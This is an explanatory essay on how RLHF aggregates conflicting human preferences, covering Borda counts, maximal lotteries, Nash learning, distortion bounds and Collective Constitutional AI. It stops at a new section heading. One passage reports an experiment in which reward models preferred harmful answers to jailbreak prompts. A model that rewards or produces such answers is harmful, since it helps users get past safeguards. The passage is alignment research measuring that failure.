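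If some preferences are so one-sided that the rewards would grow without limit, developers can add a penalty on large rewards, (λ/2) Σ r(y)². The penalty adds a multiple of r(y) to the left-hand side, which still increases with r(y), so the ranking still follows Borda.

The equation in step 2 is much older than RLHF. Halpern and colleagues trace it to Ernst Zermelo, who used it to rank competitors in the 1920s, and to Bradley and Terry, who rediscovered it in 1952. These early authors assumed that the vote shares really came from a Bradley–Terry model. Anderson and colleagues stated the result in nearly its present form in 2009, and Rajkumar and Agarwal explored similar results in 2014.

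In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved the result for RLHF with any *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects people's comparisons but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is. They also tested it on artificial data, where the options were numbers between 0 and 1. An option below 0.8 was worth its own number, and an option above 0.8 was worth either double its number or nothing, depending on a coin toss the model couldn't see. These risky options had the highest average value but only middling Borda scores, because they lost to nearly every other option half the time. The learned scores closely followed the Borda scores, not the average values.

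### A contested question

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether it is wrong to help a terminally ill person who wants to die. Answer A says it isn't wrong and explains why, answer B sets out the arguments on both sides without taking a position, and answer C says it is wrong. Suppose also that the annotators split as they did over the photograph, with 60% ranking A over B over C and 40% ranking B over C over A. The minority wants the chatbot to stay neutral, but if it has to take a side, they want it to oppose assisted dying.

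As with the photograph, B wins the Borda count by 1.4 points to 1.2. Solving the equations in step 2 gives rewards of about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. The fitted model therefore predicts that 58% of annotators prefer B to A, when only 40% do. It also predicts 78% for A over C (actually 60%) and 82% for B over C (actually 100%). With one score per answer, the model can't reproduce all three vote shares, and it matches only the total for each answer.

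B wins because everyone finds it acceptable. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda favours answers that do reasonably well against most alternatives and ranks divisive answers lower, even when a majority supports them. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) calls the same outcome counterintuitive in an example about favourite colours.

The result is easier to defend on assisted dying, because many people would say that a chatbot with millions of users should stay neutral on such a question. But a developer who looked only at the trained model might conclude that most annotators wanted neutrality, even though 60% preferred an answer that took a side. The same mechanism favours bland answers to questions where there is no good reason to be neutral.

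The minority gets this protection only if the candidates include a compromise. With two answers, Borda is the same as majority rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are US aid for low-income students. Training on their comparisons would make the chatbot mention the grants less, because the comparisons don't show how badly the other students need the information.

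### Majority labels turn Borda into Copeland

Many developers discard the vote shares before training. According to Halpern and colleagues, the developers of several prominent systems kept only the majority's choice for each pair and treated the other votes as noise. Every P(y, z) is then 1 or 0, so the sum in step 2 is the number of rivals y beats, which is y's Copeland score. The rest of the proof still holds, as long as training penalises large scores.

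In the example, A beats both other answers and B beats only C, so the reward model now ranks A first. A step that looks like data cleaning has changed the chatbot's answer to a moral question. It has also made the size of the minority irrelevant, because A would get the same score whether 51% or 99% of annotators preferred it.

### Near-duplicate answers

An answer's Borda score depends on which other answers it is compared with. Suppose 70% of annotators rank A over B over C, and 30% rank B over C over A. A wins by an average of 1.4 points to 1.3. Then someone adds a paraphrase of C, and every annotator ranks it right next to the original. B gains a full point on average, because everyone prefers B to both versions of C, while A gains only 0.7. B now wins by 2.3 to 2.1, although no annotator has changed how they rank A, B and C.

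Voting theorists call such options *clones*. They are a particular problem for language models, which tend to produce the same few answers in many wordings. The number of versions of C among the candidates then reflects the model that wrote them more than what people want.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that standard reward training has this weakness. They asked for a method in which adding an answer sufficiently similar to an existing one changes the rewards as little as we like. Their solution gives each answer y a weight w(y) and minimises

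L_w(r) = −Σ w(y) · w(z) · P(y, z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z)) + (λ/2) Σ w(y) · r(y)²

The weights come from each answer's *embedding*, a list of numbers that captures the text's content and serves as its position in space. An answer's weight is the fraction of the space that lies closer to it than to any other candidate. Near-duplicates share a region, so together they get roughly the weight one would have had alone. If A, B and C start with a third each, the two versions of C end up with about a sixth each. A's weighted vote share against the other answers is then (0.7 + 0.7)/3, or about 0.47, and B's is (0.3 + 1)/3, or about 0.43, so A wins again.

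Procaccia and colleagues tried both methods on descriptions of Paris. A language model wrote the descriptions and also played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With standard training, descriptions about romance got the highest average reward, but after near-duplicates were added, descriptions about art did. With the weighted loss, the averages barely changed. The experiment shows that the problem can occur, but they don't claim to know how common it is. They note that ordinary descriptions of Paris may not divide so neatly into topics.

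The weights also depend on the embedding, the measure of distance and the boundaries of the space. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord faced a similar difficulty when they gave each option a size, because somebody had to decide how large each option was, whereas here the embedding largely determines it. The proof assumes that people value nearby answers almost equally, which could be badly wrong for moral questions. "It is wrong" and "it is not wrong" differ by one word, and if an embedding placed them close together, the method would treat opposite verdicts as near-duplicates. The theory also requires many comparisons for every pair, and Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar answers when there are too few.

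### Overruling everyone

If every annotator prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets more Borda points from each of them, so its total is higher. The idealised reward model therefore always gives a unanimously preferred answer the higher score. A real one may not, because it computes all the scores from features of the text using the same parameters, so each answer's score can't be set separately.

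In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), Ge, Halpern and colleagues studied the simplest case, where the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. They proved that training can then rank one answer above another even when every annotator prefers the other. This holds for the Bradley–Terry loss and for a wide class of other convex losses, even when the developer has every annotator's complete ranking.

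This version of their construction uses invented names for the features. Each answer has a bluntness score and a detail score. Two thirds of annotators like both, with weights of 1 for bluntness and 3 for detail. The other third dislike bluntness and don't care about detail, so their weights are −1 and 0.

| Answer | Bluntness | Detail | Value to the majority | Value to the minority | Fitted reward (approx.) |
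|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 | 5 | −2 | 0.94 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.47 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c′ | −0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.01 | −0.005 |

The full example also includes slightly less blunt copies of a and b. Everyone prefers c′ to c, the majority because it has more detail and the minority because it is less blunt. The two groups disagree about a, b and c, and the Borda scores of these three answers are evenly spaced. Bluntness alone reproduces that spacing, so the fitted model gives bluntness a weight of about 0.47 and detail a weight of about 0. It therefore scores c′ below c, because c′ is less blunt. Since c and c′ are so similar, misordering them adds almost nothing to the loss, while changing the weights would make the large disagreements fit worse.

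The mistake can grow when the model scores new answers, even though it looks trivial here. Everyone would also prefer an answer with −1 for bluntness and 0.5 for detail over c, and the model would give it a reward of about −0.47. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) point out in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* that the original proof contains an incorrect parameter value, but correcting it leaves the theorem intact.

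Majority labels don't solve the problem. Ge and colleagues showed that a model trained on them follows the majority on every pair whenever some weighting of the features allows it. However, no method that uses only the majority's choices and scores answers by a weighted sum of features can always respect unanimous preferences. Their method fills the ranking from the top, giving each position to the answer with the highest Copeland score among those that some set of weights could put there without reversing a unanimous preference. This requires solving many small optimisation problems, and it can fail if people's rankings don't come from weighted sums of the features.

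### Enforcing the conditions

In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) ask whether developers could keep their usual training method and still respect unanimity. They treat written principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness as the voters. Thousands of annotators rarely all agree, but two or three principles will often favor the same answer. A violation would then mean that the reward model gives a higher score to an answer that is both less helpful and more harmful.

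A more flexible reward model can still violate unanimity. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that this can happen when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree. It can also happen with a neural network that has one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, for a suitable limit on the size of its parameters. They conjecture that the same holds for deeper networks and transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. But these are worst cases, and the counterexamples become more elaborate as the reward model becomes more flexible. The one for polynomials of degree 2 uses 8 carefully placed answers, while the one for degree 10 uses 112. The theorems don't show how often a large reward model would violate unanimity on ordinary data.

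Changing the data is more promising. Hollender and Kraiczy treat the weights as a limited resource, and comparisons that are common, or that involve very different answers, have the most influence on how training allocates it. For rewards that are weighted sums, they proved that training respects unanimity if the comparisons cover all directions in the feature space evenly and the compared answers are always the same distance apart. Covering the directions evenly isn't enough on its own. A developer can equalise the distances by rescaling, but may need to reweight the data or collect more to cover the directions evenly.

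Even with this ideal data, the reward model can go against a majority. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is a defect. If the voters form two blocs, strict majority rule would switch completely from one bloc's values to the other's as support passed 50%, and a gradual change may be better.

Nasipuri and colleagues took the data as given and added the conditions to the optimisation. Their method lets each answer's reward deviate from the weighted sum of its features. It keeps these deviations small while requiring the final scores to match every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as cycles allow. The deviations exist only for answers in the dataset, so a developer could score new answers only with the weighted sum. A second version therefore also penalises comparisons that the weighted sum gets wrong.

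They tested the weighted sums on data from the Habermas Machine, a project in which groups of five people ranked four statements that a language model had written on a topic they were discussing. With 500 topics at a time, ordinary Bradley–Terry training reversed 2.24% of unanimous preferences and 22.71% of other majority preferences. Their method reduced these figures to 0.44% and 1.72%. So this simple kind of reward model does violate unanimity on real preferences, but fairly rarely. The 22.71% figure is harder to interpret, since a method that approximates Borda is bound to overrule some majorities. Both Bradley–Terry figures describe the comparisons used for fitting, not new statements.

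### One vote per pair

Real preference data look very different from the theorem's complete table of vote shares. Developers often generate two new answers for an annotator to compare and never use that pair again, so the pair gets only one vote, which may come from someone in the minority.

Suppose a different randomly chosen annotator judges each of the three pairs in the 60/40 example. A has a 36% chance of winning both of its comparisons, and B has a 40% chance. In the remaining 24% of cases, the three votes form a cycle and the answers tie. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Xiao and others that RLHF does follow majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison. This fits the Copeland result, since a single label also makes every vote share 1 or 0. However, the majority in each comparison is then just one person's vote,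 which is weak evidence about what most people prefer.

A large reward model partly makes up for this by learning from similar answers to similar prompts. That probably brings it closer to Borda again, because it is trained on many votes on roughly the same choice. But this learning relies on shared parameters, which can also break unanimity. The annotators also may not represent the people who will use the system.

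Siththaranjan and colleagues measured what happens when a reward model combines conflicting judgments. They used HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic in which half the comparisons record which answer was more helpful and honest, and the other half which was less harmful. The reward model's input doesn't include which instruction the annotator was given, so the annotators following each instruction are like a bloc of voters. The researchers tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a chatbot to give a harmful answer.

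| Training data | Preferred the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Picked the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model judged helpfulness nearly as well as the specialist, but it preferred the harmful answer in a quarter of the tests. Siththaranjan and colleagues attribute this to the hidden vote, in which a harmful answer can win if it is helpful enough. Most ways of averaging the two goals would probably produce something similar, so the result doesn't show that Borda in particular is the cause.

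They also trained models that give each answer a range of possible scores. In one version, the text accounted for 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the mixture. A developer could use this drop to detect the conflict without knowing its source. In the best version, ranking answers by the low end of their range reduced the jailbreak figure to 13.4%, with 66.2% accuracy on helpfulness.

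### How training amplifies a narrow lead

Training a policy on the reward model can widen a narrow lead and amplify any distortion from the Borda count. Suppose the three answers about assisted dying start out equally likely. With a fairly strong penalty for moving away from the starting model (β = 1), the idealised policy gives the neutral answer, B, a probability of 51%, against 38% for A and 11% for C. With a weaker penalty (β = 5), B rises to 82% and A falls to 18%, even though 60% of annotators prefer A to B.

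In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) showed that this can happen even if the reward model captures people's preferences perfectly. If 51% of people prefer one of two answers and training has no penalty, the best policy gives that answer every time. They call the disappearance of the minority's answer *preference collapse*.

The penalty doesn't generally restore the original proportions, because it pulls the policy towards a starting model that has biases of its own. In the earlier example with two answers and a 60/40 split, the trained model matched the annotators at β = 1 only because both answers were equally likely at the start. With the same split and β, training would raise the preferred answer's probability from 80% to 86%, or from 20% to 27%, depending on the starting model.

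Xiao and colleagues measured the mismatch on two small, older language models, using a divergence that is zero when the policy's probabilities match the reward model's preferences. After standard training, it was 2.23 for Llama-2-7B and 1.16 for OPT-1.3B. Replacing the usual penalty with a term that encourages varied answers reduced it to 1.57 and 0.68. The divergence measures agreement with the reward model, so it wouldn't show any distortion from the earlier Borda count.

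Annotators disagree often enough for this to matter. Xiao and colleagues cite disagreement rates of 23% and 37% from two well-known RLHF projects. They also cite a 2023 study by Santurkar and colleagues, which found that language models often assigned a probability of more than 99% to the dominant opinion on a question. One would expect this pattern from amplification, although the models' original training data could also have contributed to it.

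## Replacing the hidden rule: lotteries, welfare and proportional shares

Fitting one reward model to everyone's comparisons gives roughly a Borda count, and strong training then amplifies the winner's lead. A developer who would rather choose the rule has to decide whether it should respect majorities, maximize average satisfaction, or give each group its share of the answers. These aims can produce different chatbots from the same ballots on a question like assisted dying.

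### A lottery that no majority opposes

A rule that respects majorities should pick the Condorcet winner when there is one. In a cycle there isn't one, and whichever answer the developer picks, a majority prefers another. A *maximal lottery* gets around this by assigning each answer a probability. Germain Kreweras proposed the idea in 1965, and Peter Fishburn developed it in the 1980s. It starts from the margin by which voters prefer answer y to answer z:

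M(y, z) = P(y, z) − P(z, y)

A lottery p is maximal if voters don't, on average, prefer any other lottery q to it:

Σ p(y) · q(z) · M(y, z) ≥ 0 for every lottery q

The sum runs over all pairs of answers. Checking p against each single answer is enough, because every lottery is a mixture of single answers.

In the cycle with three equal groups, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by a margin of 1/3. The lottery picks them with probabilities a, b and c. Its average margin against A is (c − b)/3, because C beats A and B loses to it. Against B it is (a − c)/3, and against C it is (b − a)/3. None of these may be negative, so c ≥ b ≥ a ≥ c, and each answer gets a probability of 1/3. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, a language model trained this way on cyclic preferences about three colours named each colour about 33% of the time, while one trained with standard RLHF settled on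 a single arbitrary colour.

The 60/40 profile has no cycle. A beats both B and C by 0.2, so any lottery that gives B or C a chance loses to A on average. The maximal lottery therefore always picks A, which 40% rank last. Borda would have picked B, their favourite. The maximal lottery would still pick A with certainty if the split were 51 to 49.

Under maximal lotteries, an option can also lose probability when voters rank it higher. Suppose 30% of voters hold each of the three rankings in the cycle, and the other 10% rank C over B over A. The lottery gives A 25%, B 50% and C 25%. If the 10% then move A above B, A's probability falls to 20%. The change weakens B, which mainly helps C, the option B beats. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists this failure of monotonicity as a weakness of the rule. In the rule's favor, *Jackpot!* cites a 2020 result by Florian Brandl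 and Felix Brandt that identifies maximal lotteries as the only rule with random outcomes that satisfies a version of Arrow's conditions suited to lotteries.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Nobody can list every answer a language model might give, so developers can't calculate a maximal lottery directly. *Nash learning from human feedback* approximates one by making two policies compete. Write P(π, π′) for the chance that a random person prefers an answer from policy π to an answer from policy π′. The aim is

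π* = argmax_π min_π′ P(π, π′)

which means the policy that does best against its toughest opponent. In practice, the model trains against earlier or altered versions of itself. A *preference model* acts as judge. It reads two answers together and predicts which one people prefer, so it can represent cycles that a reward model can't.

The judge may not be much more accurate than a reward model on ordinary data. In the summarisation experiments in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a preference model reached a peak accuracy of about 0.78 on test comparisons, compared with 0.76 for a reward model of the same size, so giving each answer a single score is apparently enough to predict most of those choices.

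As in RLHF, developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, equal to τ times each policy's distance from that model. If the three answers on assisted dying start out equally likely and τ = 0.1, the equilibrium in the 60/40 profile gives A about 64%, B 31% and C 5%. With τ = 0.01, A is practically certain. The minority therefore still sees its favourite answer when τ = 0.1, but only because the starting model happened to give it.

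A maximal lottery improves on Borda because exact copies of an answer don't affect it. But near-copies still can, however close they are to the original, as Halpern and colleagues note in their survey.

### What comparisons leave out

Suppose 60% of people would gain 1 from switching to a new answer and 40% would lose 1. The average effect is a gain of 0.2 per person. If the 40% would lose 5 instead, the average effect is a loss of 1.4. The vote is 60 to 40 in both cases, so no rule based only on the votes can distinguish them.

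Inconsistent voters make the problem less severe. Suppose each person i values answer y at u_i(y), on a scale from 0 to 1, and chooses it over z with probability

1 / (1 + e^−η(u_i(y) − u_i(z)))

A higher η means more consistent choices. Suppose the majority on assisted dying values A at 1, B at 0.9 and C at 0, while the minority values them at 0, 1 and 0.9. With η = 5, majority voters choose A over B only 62% of the time because they value the two almost equally, while minority voters almost always choose B. A then gets only 38% of all votes, so B wins the majority comparison as well as having the higher average value. With η = 20, majority voters choose A consistently enough for it to win with 53%.

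This works only if people waver more when they care less. That is probably true of many choices, but someone can be completely certain about something trivial.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much welfare a method can lose under this model. A method's *distortion* is the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and 2 means that the method could achieve only half the possible average utility. The definition assumes that utilities can be compared between people, which Sen's result showed to be necessary.

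With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(η/2) · (1 + e^−η) / (1 − e^−η)

Nash learning achieves exactly this minimum distortion with unlimited data. RLHF without a penalty, which picks the Borda winner, has a distortion of at most the square of the minimum. For large η, RLHF's worst-case distortion is at least about η, which is twice the minimum.

| η | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Nash learning, and the best any method can guarantee | Upper limit for Borda |
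|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

Some loss is unavoidable because very different populations can produce the same votes. Suppose η = 5 and about 9% of people value one special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0. Everyone else values the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.04. The 9% choose the special answer almost every time, while the rest vote against it only 55% of the time. Every comparison comes out 50/50, so the votes don't show which answer is special. Yet its average value is about 0.092, compared with 0.036 for each of the others.

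The proof that Nash learning does no worse than the minimum is short:

1. The Nash policy at least ties in a vote against every other policy, including the one with the highest average utility.
2. Let σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) and ℓ = (σ(η) − ½)/η. For any utilities u and v between 0 and 1, σ(η(u − v)) − ½ ≤ η(u/4 − ℓv).
3. Take u from the Nash policy's answers and v from the best policy's, then average over people and answers. By step 1 the left side is at least 0, so 0 ≤ W_Nash/4 − ℓ · W_best, where W is average utility.
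4. Therefore W_best/W_Nash ≤ 1/(4ℓ), which is the formula above.

The gap between the methods grows when the trained model has to stay close to its starting model. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three answers where nearly all comparisons involve one popular answer that the starting model almost never gives. The reward fitted to those comparisons ranks the other two answers in the wrong order, and the trained model has to choose between those two. In cases like this, RLHF's distortion grows exponentially with η, while Nash learning keeps the same bound.

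These are worst cases, and the exponential one requires the compared answers to differ greatly from what the starting model would say. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the answers come from the starting model. A 2026 follow-up by Kazusato Oko and colleagues calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner" in its title. A better guarantee also doesn't mean a better result every time. If voters on assisted dying were perfectly consistent, the maximal lottery would choose A, with an average value of 0.6, while Borda would choose B, with 0.94.

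### Asking for more than one comparison

When two answers each get half the votes, the voters may all be indifferent and choosing at random, or half may strongly prefer each answer. Asking the same people a second, similar question would help to distinguish these cases. If they were choosing at random, each person's two votes would match about half the time, but if they had strong preferences, the votes would nearly always match.

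According to the survey by Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person are enough to infer the full distribution of preferences, under fairly mild assumptions about how those preferences are structured. A developer could then maximise any welfare measure, including ones that favour equality. For example, one answer might be worth 2 to everyone, and another worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but multiplying people's utilities instead of adding them favours the first.

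The lower bound on distortion for Borda and Nash learning still holds when each person makes many comparisons, because both methods pool the votes and ignore who gave which answer.

Best-of-three questions can reveal differences that pairwise comparisons miss. Suppose half of one population ranks A over B over C and the other half ranks C over B over A. In a second population, half ranks B over A over C and half ranks C over A over B. Both populations split 50/50 on every pair. But a single best-of-three question would show that B is nobody's favourite in the first population and the favourite of half the voters in the second.

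Response times are even easier to collect, since software can record them without extra questions. A quick choice often indicates a strong preference. But I expect moral questions to be an exception for some people, who may hesitate because the decision matters to them.

### Shares in proportion to support

A welfare maximiser can still ignore a minority completely. Without a penalty, Nash learning also leads to the preference collapse seen in RLHF. To prevent this, Kim and colleagues propose *population-proportional alignment*, which requires each answer's probability to be at least α times the share of people who rank it first. At α = 1, the probabilities match the shares, as in random dictatorship.

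Pairwise comparisons don't reveal those shares, as the two evenly split populations show, but they do set an upper limit. If only 40% of people prefer B to A, at most 40% can have B as their favourite. Let u(y) be answer y's lowest vote share against any rival. Kim and colleagues set

π(y) = u(y) / Σ u(z)

In the 60/40 profile, u is 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0 for C, so the policy gives A 60% of the time and B 40%, which is exactly proportional. In the population split evenly between A over B over C and C over B over A, every u is 0.5 and each answer gets a third. B gets too much, since nobody ranks it first, and A and C each get a third instead of a half, which is two thirds of their fair share. With three answers, no method that uses only pairwise comparisons can guarantee more than two thirds of the fair share, and with m answers the limit is 2/m.

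Kim and colleagues tested a version with an adjustable setting that moves the policy from proportional shares towards the Condorcet winner. They used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. People preferred RLHF's choices to a random film about 78% of the time and Nash learning's about 77% of the time, but both methods had an α of 0. The fully proportional policy had an α of 0.49, and people preferred its choices to a random film 60% of the time.

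They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, and compared the results with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that uses no separate reward model. The win rates here are against the original model.

| Data | Proportional: win rate | Proportional: α | DPO: win rate | DPO: α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite colours, 1,000 simulated people | 62% | 0.09 | 86% | 0.00 |
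| Answers for different levels of expertise | 76% | 0.14 | 77% | 0.13 |
| Answers in different styles | 84% | 0.50 | 85% | 0.38 |

An α of 0.09 means at least one group got less than a tenth of its proportional share, so the method was far from its goal on colours. On the other two tasks, GPT-4.1 supplied the comparisons and sorted the trained model's answers into groups. Kim and colleagues think errors in this sorting partly hid the effect of the setting.

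### Several reward models instead of one

Another approach keeps the disagreement in the reward itself. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) trains a weighted set of reward models, called an ensemble. The ensemble is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every two answers, the total weight of the models that score the first higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it. For the 60/40 profile, two models would be enough, one for each ranking, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Proportionality here applies to every comparison, whereas Kim and colleagues count only first choices.

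Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, even for one prompt with every vote share known. But an approximately calibrated ensemble can be small, since a number of models proportional to 1/ε is enough to keep the average squared error below ε. The researchers also proved that removing models with extreme views need not reduce accuracy much.

In practice, they trained the models one at a time, each on the errors left by the previous ones. They used Llama-3-8B, a fairly small language model, to build ensembles of eight reward models on each of four datasets of about 3,200 to 263,000 comparisons. Two to four models often matched the annotators' vote shares better than any single model that picks a winner for each pair, and the gains levelled off at around six. Such a single model is rather easy to beat, since always picking the majority's answer treats a 60/40 split as 100/0. An ordinary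 Bradley–Terry model can also predict a 60/40 split, although it still gives the policy only one ranking to follow.

The ensemble doesn't recover the real groups of annotators, because many different mixtures produce the same vote shares. Developers also have to decide how to use the ensemble. They could show answers from several models, merge them into one, pick the model closest to a user's stated views, or choose one at random according to the weights.

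### Protecting the worst-off group

Proportional shares still leave a small group with little. *MaxMin-RLHF*, which Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead maximises the satisfaction of the least satisfied group. A group's size then doesn't matter, so 2% of users can determine the policy if they are the hardest to please. Kim and colleagues object that such methods generally require developers to know who belongs to which group, and developers often don't.

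*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method that protects every group at once by giving different users different answers. The paper compares each group's average utility with what the best single lottery would give that group. The method keeps a lottery for each group and gives each user a weighted mixture of their groups' lotteries, so groups can overlap. It needs only one comparison per person, and every group gets the same worst-case guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population. Small groups need more data, because the error depends on how many of their members take part.

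They tested this on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with six overlapping groups defined by traits such as age and expertise. Their method gave the worst-served group an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning. Serving coffees almost at random, with no learning, would have given 1.12, which is better than ordinary Nash learning.

In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing 16 types of people. The figures were 1.07 for the new method, 1.36 for Nash learning and 1.74 for choosing uniformly at random, which often gave one of two factually wrong answers. Neither test involved training a language model. Brodkey and colleagues chose the groups partly because their preferences differed from the average, which probably increased the new method's advantage.

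### Which aims conflict

The assisted dying example shows how far the aims diverge. The table uses the same values as before, with perfectly consistent voters.

| Aim | Policy | Value to majority | Value to minority | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect majorities | A always | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Proportional shares | A 60%, B 40% | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| Highest average | B always | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
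| Help the worst-off group | A 9%, B 91% | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Different answers for each group | A for the majority, B for the minority | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Kim and colleagues proved that no policy can both guarantee every group a share and always choose the Condorcet winner. The 60/40 profile is enough to show this, because A would have to get all the probability and B would have to get some. Proportional shares also lower the average value whenever they give any probability to an answer whose average value is below the highest.

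Majority rule and welfare conflict less directly. Nash learning follows majorities and has the best possible worst-case distortion, but it can fail to choose the answer with the highest average value, as it does here. The developer might not know this had happened, because the votes would be the same if the majority valued B at only 0.2, and A would then have the higher average, at 0.60 against 0.52.

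Other conflicts depend on the data. Proportional training lowered the win rate by 24 percentage points on colours but by only about one on expertise and style. With coffee, every group did better under the divided policy than under Nash learning, so protecting the worst-served group didn't make the others worse off.

### Random and divided answers to moral questions

A lottery is easy to accept for colours or story ideas, where variety is useful, but harder to accept from a chatbot that tells one person assisted dying isn't wrong and declines to take a position with the next. The proportions would be fair over thousands of conversations, but each user sees only one answer and may take it for a considered judgment. The lottery is easier to defend in a true cycle, because any fixed answer would also be arbitrary. Even then, the chatbot could describe the disagreement instead of choosing a side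 at random. Halpern and colleagues warn against calibration on highly contested issues, where they think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer.

Dividing the answers by group avoids the randomness and scores best in the table. For coffee, that is reason enough to choose it, since one person's cup doesn't affect anybody else. But a chatbot that tells each group what it already believes about assisted dying could reinforce those beliefs and leave users unaware of good objections.

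The table also includes only the people who receive the answers. A platform could show the "Napalm Girl" photograph without a warning screen to users who prefer that, and with one to everyone else. Each user might be satisfied, but the objection that the photograph violates Phan Thi Kim Phúc's dignity would remain, and she may not be one of the voters.

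## Voting on principles instead of answers

A platform could protect Phan Thi Kim Phúc without giving her a vote if its users voted for a general rule, such as "respect the dignity of people in photographs". Anyone can also read a written principle and object to it, which is hard to do with a reward model, and a principle can cover cases that no annotator has compared. But somebody has to turn the winning principles into training data, which takes many decisions that the voters never see.

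The usual way to train on principles is Anthropic's *Constitutional AI*. Developers write a list of principles, called a constitution. For each prompt, a grader model selects which of two answers better fits a principle. These judgments replace some of the annotators' comparisons, and training then continues much as in RLHF.

### A constitution from the public

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked members of the American public to help write a constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the process. A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and location, but lacked the data to match by race.

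Participants also had to have discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. The researchers added this filter because people in the pilots had submitted confused or off-topic statements. They expected it to introduce little bias, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. But having heard of ChatGPT is a much weaker requirement than having read about AI and discussed it, so the sample probably overrepresented people interested in AI.

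The vote took place on Polis, an online platform that shows people short statements and lets them agree, disagree or pass. After casting 30 votes, participants could add their own statements. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The Collective Intelligence Project was the sole moderator. It removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and statements that a constitution couldn't implement, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". The remaining 275 statements received an average of at most about 139 votes each. Most participants voted on only a small part of the list.

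The researchers had started the list with 21 examples, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution. Huang and colleagues think the examples made little difference, because only the first few voters were especially likely to see them. Yet at least six ended up in the final constitution, some after merging. One of these is a principle about freedom, equality and protection against discrimination, which the researchers wrote and participants supported. Anthropic's blog post about the project, *Collective Constitutional AI*, cites it to illustrate the overlap between the public's principles and the company's.

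### Agreement across groups

To choose among the 275 statements, the researchers used a score called *group-aware consensus*. Polis first places participants on a two-dimensional map according to how they voted, and a clustering algorithm divides them into groups. Here it found two, with 708 and 386 members before the researchers removed invalid participants. The score of a statement s is

GAC(s) = Π P(agree | g, s)

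where the product runs over the groups g, and P(agree | g, s) is the estimated chance that a random member of group g agrees with s. Suppose everyone in the larger group and half of the smaller one agree with a statement. It has 82% support overall but scores only 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. A statement with 80% support in each group scores 0.64.

The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution, because they worried that training might fail with a constitution of a very different length. The cutoff score of 0.723, slightly above the median of 0.70, was therefore a result of this target length and not of a judgment about how much agreement a principle needs.

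With this cutoff, a statement fails if more than 27.7% of either group doesn't agree with it, even if the other group is unanimous. In the smaller group, 27.7% is about a tenth of all participants. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process a kind of majority rule, which understates how well it protects the smaller group. But the process protects only the groups that the algorithm finds. If 5% of each group objects to a statement and everyone else agrees, the statement scores 0.90 and passes easily, however serious the objection.

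The number of groups also affects which statement wins. A statement with 90% support in the first group and 80% in the second scores 0.72, the same as a statement with the reverse. If the algorithm split the second group into two identical halves, the scores would become 0.58 and 0.65, and the second group's favourite would win. My Favourite Theory had a similar problem when ethical theories were split into versions.

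Participants agreed on most statements. The groups did not agree on whether the common good or individual liberty should come first, so two statements about this failed. A procedure that selects for consensus will tend to leave such questions out, but the trained model still has to deal with them.

### From statements to a trained model

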